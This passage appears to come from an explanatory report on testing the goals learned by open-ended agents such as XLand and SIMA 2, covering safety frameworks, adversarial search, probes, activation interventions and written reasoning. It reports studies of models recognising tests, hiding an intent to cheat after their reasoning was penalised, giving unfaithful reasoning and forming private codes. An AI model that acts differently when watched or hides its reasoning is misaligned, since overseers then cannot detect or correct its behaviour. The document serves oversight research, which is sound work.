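Sheth and colleagues also propose overseers that evolve with the system, possibly open-ended themselves, and learn to assess new kinds of artifact. A fixed monitor trained on XLand would probably miss misbehaviour in a Genie kitchen, so the overseer has to adapt. But its error rate changes as it adapts, so people would have to check a fresh sample of its verdicts at every round, as with SIMA 2's judge.

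A *novelty budget* limits how much successive artifacts can differ. Applied to the task setter, it could cap $w$. If no task may become more than twice as likely from one training round to the next, and the generator may not add new tasks, a bound of 0.026% grows to at most 0.8% after five rounds without a retest, and to at most 26% after ten. Testers can use such a budget to schedule retests, though it reduces speed and novelty. It doesn't limit changes in the agent, which may learn a new habit from a nearly unchanged set of tasks.

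*Constrained exploration* would keep the system close to behaviour already known to be safe. This makes sense for a robot in a real kitchen. In a simulated one, a broken plate harms nobody, and banning dangerous actions could hide the behaviour that testers need to see. Closeness is also hard to measure. In the worlds where the other player always leads the way to the sphere, an agent that follows the player behaves almost identically to one that seeks the sphere, so the follower would stay well within the limits until the other player went somewhere else.

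### Using the generator to look for failures

The software that generates training worlds can also search for worlds where the agent fails. Regret-based training already searches for worlds where the agent misses reward, but a safety test should score the harm the agent does, or how far it departs from its stated goal. Sheth and colleagues suggest applying such adversarial testing to the whole open-ended process as it runs, not only to a finished model.

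When an agent rarely fails, testing provides few examples of failure to guide a search for more. In 2018, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by studying weaker versions of an agent, which fail more often. They trained a network to predict which situations cause these failures and used it to choose tests for the stronger agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures and estimated their frequency many times faster than random testing. Developers using open-ended training can obtain many weaker versions by saving checkpoints throughout. But the method works best when the stronger agent fails in the same kinds of situation as the weaker ones, so it may miss failures caused by behaviour that first appears in a new checkpoint.

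Testers can use a targeted search and still estimate how often failures happen if they weight the results by how common each kind of world is. Suppose a certain kind of world makes up 0.1% of the task mix, and a tester runs 500 tests in such worlds and 500 elsewhere. The agent does harm in 50 of the first 500 tests and none of the others. The estimated rate of harm over the whole mix is $0.1\%\times10\%$, or 0.01%. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would have included about one such world and would probably have shown no harm at all. However, a targeted search that finds no harm may just have missed the worlds where it occurs.

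In 2024, Mikayel Samvelyan and colleagues applied open-ended search to TiZero, a program trained for 45 days to play simulated eleven-a-side football. They searched for varied starting positions where TiZero had high regret, and found weaknesses in its tactics. They were testing for poor play, not wrong goals. To test for wrong goals, researchers could have the generator favour worlds where two candidate goals lead to different actions, such as versions B and C of the two-door room, and then observe which way the agent goes.

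A search for agent failures in worlds generated by Genie would also tend to find errors in the worlds themselves, so a tester would have to rebuild each apparent failure in a conventional simulator before drawing conclusions about the agent.

### What Google DeepMind tests and publishes

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) contains the company's rules for testing its most capable models. It defines levels of ability at which a model could cause serious harm and the precautions to take when a model reaches them.

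Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has changed its approach to misalignment between versions. Version 3.0, from September 2025, described an exploratory way to detect when a model becomes good enough at *instrumental reasoning* (working out which steps would serve a goal) that it could undermine human control, but set no explicit criteria for accepting this risk. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was adding protocols for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and extending its safety reviews to large internal deployments of such models.

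Version 3.1 adds a level called Stealth and Situational Awareness. A model reaches it when its instrumental reasoning lets it discover and use details of its situation, and get round basic oversight, well enough that significant loss of human control can't be ruled out. Google DeepMind then commits to periodically assessing the remaining misalignment risk, and may consider the model's tendencies as well as its abilities. One acceptable outcome is a judgement that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That judgement would need the kind of evidence that tests of learned goals provide.

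The rules for retesting suit an open-ended agent less well. After each round of post-training, the company tests various checkpoints for new or much improved abilities. It repeats the full assessment only if these could undermine its reasons for judging the risk acceptable. An agent that has switched from seeking the sphere to following the other player has gained no ability, so this rule alone would not trigger a new assessment. The framework also requires precautions to reduce misalignment risk to an acceptable level before external and high-risk internal deployment, but not before further development. An open-ended agent could therefore train for a long time before the requirement applied. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

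SIMA 2 may not count as a frontier model. The framework covers general models whose abilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models, but Google made SIMA 2 by training one of its smaller models to play games. The company may check other models for large gains in ability, but doesn't commit to doing so.

The announcements of these systems contain little about safety tests. Google DeepMind's announcement of SIMA 2 singles out the agent's ability to improve itself as a reason for care, and mentions work with an internal responsibility team and early access for a small group of academics and game developers. Google DeepMind (2025) also said that Genie 3's open-ended, real-time worlds raise new safety challenges, and that it had worked with the same team. Newsbricks' *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 With Interactive Simulations* reports, citing the company, that Genie 4 has undergone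 internal safety evaluations and has safeguards against showing users harmful content. These safeguards don't address what an agent might learn in Genie 4's worlds.

A search found no published tests of the goals learned by SIMA 2 or any other agent trained in Genie worlds. Google DeepMind may have run such tests without publishing them.

Google publishes much more about its general models. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of loss-of-control risks and another of alignment, which covers specification gaming, cheating and overreach. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that the 217-page report shows Argon is much more likely than its predecessors to recognise that it is being tested. How much this affects the results is unclear, with evidence in both directions. In one case, Argon reasoned that it must not hijack a compiler because doing so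 would make it a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper.

Argon behaved well in that case, but a tester who saw only its actions couldn't tell whether it would do the same when it expected no research paper. All the bounds above assume that the agent can't distinguish a test from ordinary use. If it can, a clean test record gives no bound on its behaviour in ordinary use, because the test never sampled those situations. XLand's agents probably don't understand when they are being tested, but they could still react to the unusual look of a hand-made world. Testers can reduce this problem by changing only one thing in an ordinary training world, such as which door the other player uses.

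## Reading goals from an agent's internals and stated reasoning

A behavioural test can distinguish two goals only in a situation where they lead to different actions. A tester who can examine the agent's network may not have to wait for such a situation. The network computes thousands of numbers called *activations* as it turns an observation into an action, and some of these may indicate which goal the agent is pursuing.

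### How XLand's agents compare the options of a goal

XLand's designers built the agent's network so that some of its goal-related computation is easy to read. One part of the network summarises what the agent has observed, without access to the goal. A *goal-attention* module then combines this summary with the stated goal and estimates the return the agent can expect. It also estimates the return for each option of the goal, as if the agent were to focus on that option until the end of the episode. The same weights produce all the estimates. If an option's estimate is higher than the one for the whole goal, the network passes on the internal state it computed for that option, and the agent's next action depends on that state.

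The design relies on a simple fact about the best possible player. If a goal $g$ has options $\hat g_1,\dots,\hat g_k$, then

$$V^*(g)\ \ge\ \max_i V^*(\hat g_i)$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable return. The whole goal can be worth more than any single option, because a player can wait to see which option turns out to be easier. The trained agent's own estimates satisfied this inequality about 90% of the time on goals with several options.

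Stooke and colleagues illustrate the module with one episode. The agent's goal had three options. The first was to put a black pyramid near a yellow sphere, and the third was to put it on an orange floor. At first the agent could see the pyramid and the floor but not the sphere, which was behind it, so its estimate was highest for the third option. About 2.5 seconds in, it saw the sphere. Its estimate for the first option rose sharply, and it carried the pyramid to the sphere instead.

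An observer who saw only the agent's movements might have thought it was lost on the way to the orange floor. The estimates explain its movements better, and they can affect its actions because the designers built them into the agent. However, this is a single episode, and the researchers observed the estimates without changing them.

The estimates also cover only the options in the stated goal. If the goal is to hold a purple sphere, the estimate should rise when the other player leads the agent towards the sphere, whether the agent is looking for the sphere or just following. The module makes no estimate for "follow the other player". A tester could enter "be near the other player" as a hypothetical goal, but the module would then predict the return under that goal, not whether the agent is pursuing it.

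### A map of the agent's internal states

Stooke and colleagues also looked for information that the agent's network was not designed to display. They recorded activations from 30,000 episodes on test tasks and fitted a *Kohonen network* to each of three parts of the agent: its memory, the part that encodes the goal, and the goal-attention module. A Kohonen network arranges the recorded states on a map so that similar states end up close together. Each state pulls the nearest point on the map towards it, and the neighbouring points a little less.

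The researchers then calculated how often each of several yes-or-no properties, such as whether the agent was holding an object, was true at every point on the map. They counted a property as present if guessing it from the map gave a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, where chance is 50%.

The memory and the goal-attention module both held information about whether the episode had just begun and whether the agent was holding something. The goal encoder held neither, but it did hold information about how many options the goal had. The agent also represented whether it was currently in a rewarding state, although it never receives its reward as an input. None of the three parts represented the truth of every predicate in the goal, including those in options the agent wasn't pursuing, so the agent seems to keep track mainly of the option it is working on.

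The internal sign of success could help expose a wrong goal. A tester could put the agent next to the other player, with no sphere within reach, and check whether the agent's internal state moves into the "rewarding" part of the map. If it does, the agent may have learned to treat being near the other player as success.

The researchers chose the properties, so the map wouldn't reveal a habit of following unless somebody labelled it. A score below 80% also doesn't prove that information is missing, because the map is fitted without labels and mainly captures large differences between states, so it can miss a small difference that matters.

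### Linear probes and why interventions are better evidence

A *linear probe* uses labels to look for one particular piece of information. The tester records many sets of activations $g$, labels each with the correct answer, and fits a list of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$. The probe's score for an answer is

$$\ell_k=w_k\cdot g$$

and it picks the answer with the highest score. If it does well on new examples, the activations contain the information in a simple form.

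Finding the sphere's position in an agent's activations with a probe doesn't show that the agent uses that information. An agent that only follows the other player still receives a picture with the sphere in it, so a probe might find the sphere's position in its activations, just as it would for an agent that looks for the sphere.

An intervention can tell the two agents apart. The tester changes the activations so that they indicate a sphere on the left when it is really on the right. One way is to add the probe's own weights to the activations:

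$$w_k\cdot(g+w_k)=w_k\cdot g+\lVert w_k\rVert^2$$

This raises the score for answer $k$. An agent that steers by this information should now go left, while a follower should keep following. The tester also has to try random changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance can alter a network's behavior.

### The cheese channels in a maze network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of the 3.5-million-parameter network behind one of the maze agents that often went to the top right corner instead of the cheese.

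They first studied the agent's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, and was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close. A statistical model using three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. The agent therefore had at least two goals, and the maze influenced which one it pursued.

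About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, or *channels*, of 16 by 16 numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high values appeared at the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels affect the agent's moves, Mini and colleagues replaced their values with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels influence the agent mostly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

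The researchers could redirect the agent by raising a single activation out of 32,768. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited activation. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

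Another experiment changed how strongly the agent pursued each goal. The researchers recorded the agent's activations with and without the cheese and computed the difference. Subtracting this difference from the agent's activations made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar vector for the top right corner drew the agent there, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtracting the cheese vector and adding the corner vector also worked when done together.

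This is strong evidence that a trained agent can contain a readable representation of something it pursues. It also suggests that an agent may have more than one goal. A tester who found only the cheese channels might conclude that cheese was the agent's goal and be surprised when it walked past cheese on its way to the corner. Mini and colleagues knew about both goals from earlier experiments, which helped them decide what to look for.

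### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush and colleagues suspected that their agent planned by tracking two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either one could also be "never" if the agent planned no such move.

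The researchers fitted probes to 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. For each square, a probe read just 32 activations. The probes predicted the agent's future moves far better than similar probes that received the board itself, so most of the computation behind the predictions happened in the agent rather than in the probes. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When they made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

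The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route:

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
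| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, which is why the comparison is necessary. But the probe vectors worked much better in every layer, so the agent does act on these plans.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of how a similar agent plans. Certain channels store future moves as routes, which the network extends forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Negative values at obstacles erase the last few steps of a blocked route so that another can replace it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tested its probes on hard levels that a player can't solve greedily, since simpler levels often don't require long-term planning.

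Reading an agent's plan could give a warning, even though a plan isn't a goal and the goal in Sokoban is already known. If the purple-sphere agent planned its route in the same way, a tester might see that the route led to the yellow cube before the agent moved. This would save only a few seconds in a simulator, but with a robot it could leave time to press the stop button.

### Goals left over from earlier training

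A tester has to decide which goals to look for, and the agent's training history can suggest some. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most agents then had a second stage of training with another object. The researchers then tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first.

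The agents' choices were consistent enough that giving each object a single score per agent predicted which of two objects the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage, agents still valued features of the first object, even when the second object didn't share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as being red, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second object's other feature.

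These results come from behaviour in small mazes, and the researchers did not examine activations. They suggest that an agent can keep pursuing a goal long after the tasks that rewarded it have left the curriculum. Brown and Young also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, which could give testers a list of possible goals to test for. It worked well for histories of one or two stages, but an XLand agent's history is far longer, and its order depends on the agent's own performance.

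An agent may also form goals within an episode. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied an agent that has to discover which shapes belong in which bucket. The agent tries one rule and switches if the feedback is bad. The researchers found internal features that matched these strategies, which suggests that a tester might be able to follow an adaptive agent's current guess about its task. This evidence is weaker than the interventions in the maze and Sokoban studies because it mainly shows a match between features and behaviour.

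### What happens to a probe when training continues

Bush and colleagues saved their agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training, and fitted new probes to each checkpoint. The agent's plans became readable at about the same time as it began to benefit from extra time to think. This approach works if somebody fits new probes every time, but problems arise when a team keeps using an old one.

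Suppose that in March, an agent's first activation is positive when the sphere is on the left, and its second activation is unrelated to the sphere. By April, training has swapped their roles. A probe that reads the first activation now does no better than chance, although the agent still represents the sphere's position.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, observed this kind of drift in language models. Within 1,500 further training steps, probes that had worked well fell to nearly chance. The information was still there. Dingeto ran the old and new versions of a model on the same inputs and fitted a map from the new activations $g'_i$ to the old ones $g_i$, which amounts to solving

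$$\min_{A,b}\ \sum_i\lVert A g'_i+b-g_i\rVert^2$$

The old probe could then read $Ag'+b$ without modification. This restored its performance in all nine cases and required no labels. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the lost performance.

Some probes remain usable for longer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) used probes to predict how well a language model would do on its tasks. A probe from step 400,000 of training still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts could be reused on a successor model. The studies used different models and looked for different things, so it is hard to say which result would apply to an open-ended agent.

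XLand's training method changes agents suddenly as well as gradually. When population-based training replaces a weak agent's weights with a stronger agent's, any probe fitted to the weak agent may immediately stop working. Each new generation also learns by imitating its teacher's actions, so there is little reason to expect its activations to line up with the teacher's. A team could record observations from the old agent, run both agents on the recording, and fit a map like Dingeto's between their activations. Nobody seems to have tried this with agents of this kind.

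A probe can stay accurate even after the agent stops acting on the information the probe detects. Suppose the March agent uses the sphere's position to decide where to go, and the April agent still represents the position but follows the other player. The probe's accuracy hasn't changed, so the tester would have to repeat the intervention on the April agent to discover that editing its representation of the sphere's position no longer changes where it goes.

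Dingeto's remedy is to train the model to keep chosen information readable in its activations. Small predictors learn to extract this information alongside the model, and training adjusts the model so that they can. In a small language model, this raised the score of a separate, newly fitted probe from about 0.8 to at least 0.95, with only a slight loss in ordinary performance. XLand's agent already has something similar, because part of its network learns to predict which predicates in its goal are true. But this method works only for information that developers have specified in advance.

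### Concepts without labels

A probe needs labelled examples. XLand's simulator can supply them, but in a Genie world they would have to come from people or a fallible model judge. If an agent develops a new concept partway through training, no one will have labelled examples of it yet.

Researchers can use a *sparse autoencoder* to look for concepts without labels. It learns a large dictionary of *features*, which are directions in the network's activations, and describes each internal state as a sum of a few of them. People then try to name a feature by looking at the situations in which it is most active. Features are difficult to follow through training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that dictionaries fitted separately to each checkpoint number their features differently, and that even two dictionaries with different random starting points learn partly different features.

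A *crosscoder* solves this by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. In a simple version, the activations at checkpoint $t$ are approximately

$$\hat x^{(t)}=b^{(t)}+\sum_f a_f\,d_f^{(t)}$$

Here $a_f$ is how active feature $f$ is for a given input, and is the same at every checkpoint. The vector $d_f^{(t)}$ is the feature's direction at checkpoint $t$, and its length shows how strongly the feature is present. For an imaginary XLand agent, the lengths might look like this:

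| Feature is active when | January | February | March |
|---|---|---|---|
| A purple object is in view | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| The other player walks away | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

The growth of the second feature would tell the team to investigate, even if nobody had thought of following as a possible goal.

A strong feature may still have little effect on behaviour, so *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), which compared checkpoints of language models, also estimated how much each feature contributed to correct answers at each checkpoint. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) questions whether a rise in a probe's accuracy during training means that the model is acquiring the concept, as researchers often assume. The concept could, for instance, have already been present in a form that the probe couldn't read.

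These studies followed language models that learned to predict text. An open-ended run keeps producing new checkpoints, so a team would have to keep refitting the dictionary and to watch recordings of the agent to interpret each new feature.

### What written reasoning adds

SIMA 2 is built on a language model, so it can state its reasoning while it plays. This avoids two problems with probes. The agent's words keep their ordinary meaning when its activations change, at least at first, and the agent can mention a goal that nobody has listed. If it wrote, "The other player knows where the sphere is, so I'll follow them," a tester would learn at once what might otherwise take a carefully designed test to discover. The Argon model's remark about ending up in a research paper was similarly informative.

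An agent's stated reasoning may be *unfaithful*, meaning that it doesn't describe what led to the action. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave reasoning models questions that included a hint to the answer, and found that the models often used the hint without mentioning it. An agent could likewise write "I'm looking for the sphere" because its instruction mentions a sphere, while something else determines where it walks.

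Training can make an agent's stated reasoning even less reliable as a guide to its goals. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a model's reasoning often revealed its intention to cheat on programming tasks. When they penalised the model for such thoughts, it could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. In SIMA 2's practice, the judge scores a video of the attempt, so the agent is under no direct pressure to write innocent-sounding reasons, but it also gets no reward for accurate ones. An agent that says it is going to the sphere and gets there by following someone earns the same score as one that searched for it.

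*Monitorability* is how well someone can predict or detect a model's behaviour, especially misbehaviour, from its reasoning. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that models were generally more monitorable when they reasoned for longer, but the company has since reported a decrease in monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. A developer who finds one version's reasoning informative therefore can't assume the same of its successor, which matters for SIMA 2's loop because it produces a new version in every round.

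Speed may also limit what SIMA 2 writes. Google DeepMind says the agent has to work with a limited context window to respond quickly. In a fast game, SIMA 2 probably makes many decisions without writing any reasoning.

A tester can check written reasoning the same way as activations, by editing it and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. If the agent writes that it will follow the other player, the tester can change the sentence to "I'll look for the sphere myself" and let the agent continue. If it follows the player anyway, the sentence probably didn't determine its behaviour.

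Activations and reasoning can also affect each other. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studied a language model that had to reach a goal in a grid. The model's activations contained a rough map of its own position and the goal's. As the model reasoned, its activations shifted from encoding locations towards encoding its next action. A tester may therefore get a clearer reading of where such an agent is heading before it starts to reason.

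Some researchers have tried using one model to turn activations into text and a second to rebuild the activations from that text. A good reconstruction is supposed to show that the text is accurate. Dingeto tested this by changing individual claims in the descriptions. In one published system, the reconstruction was good overall but depended on only about 2% of the specific claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound, because the test misses some claims that matter. In a simulated setting where the true content was known, pairs of models trained together developed private codes, in which false statements helped the second model rebuild the activations.

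Probes were better at catching such false claims. In a model trained to keep certain information readable, a separate probe nearly always rated true claims about that information above false ones, even when another program had edited the text to get a good reconstruction score. A developer could similarly check an agent's statements about its goal by comparing "I'm looking for the sphere" with a probe's prediction of where the agent is heading. The developer would have to fit the probe to the current checkpoint, using examples in which the sphere and the other player are in different places.
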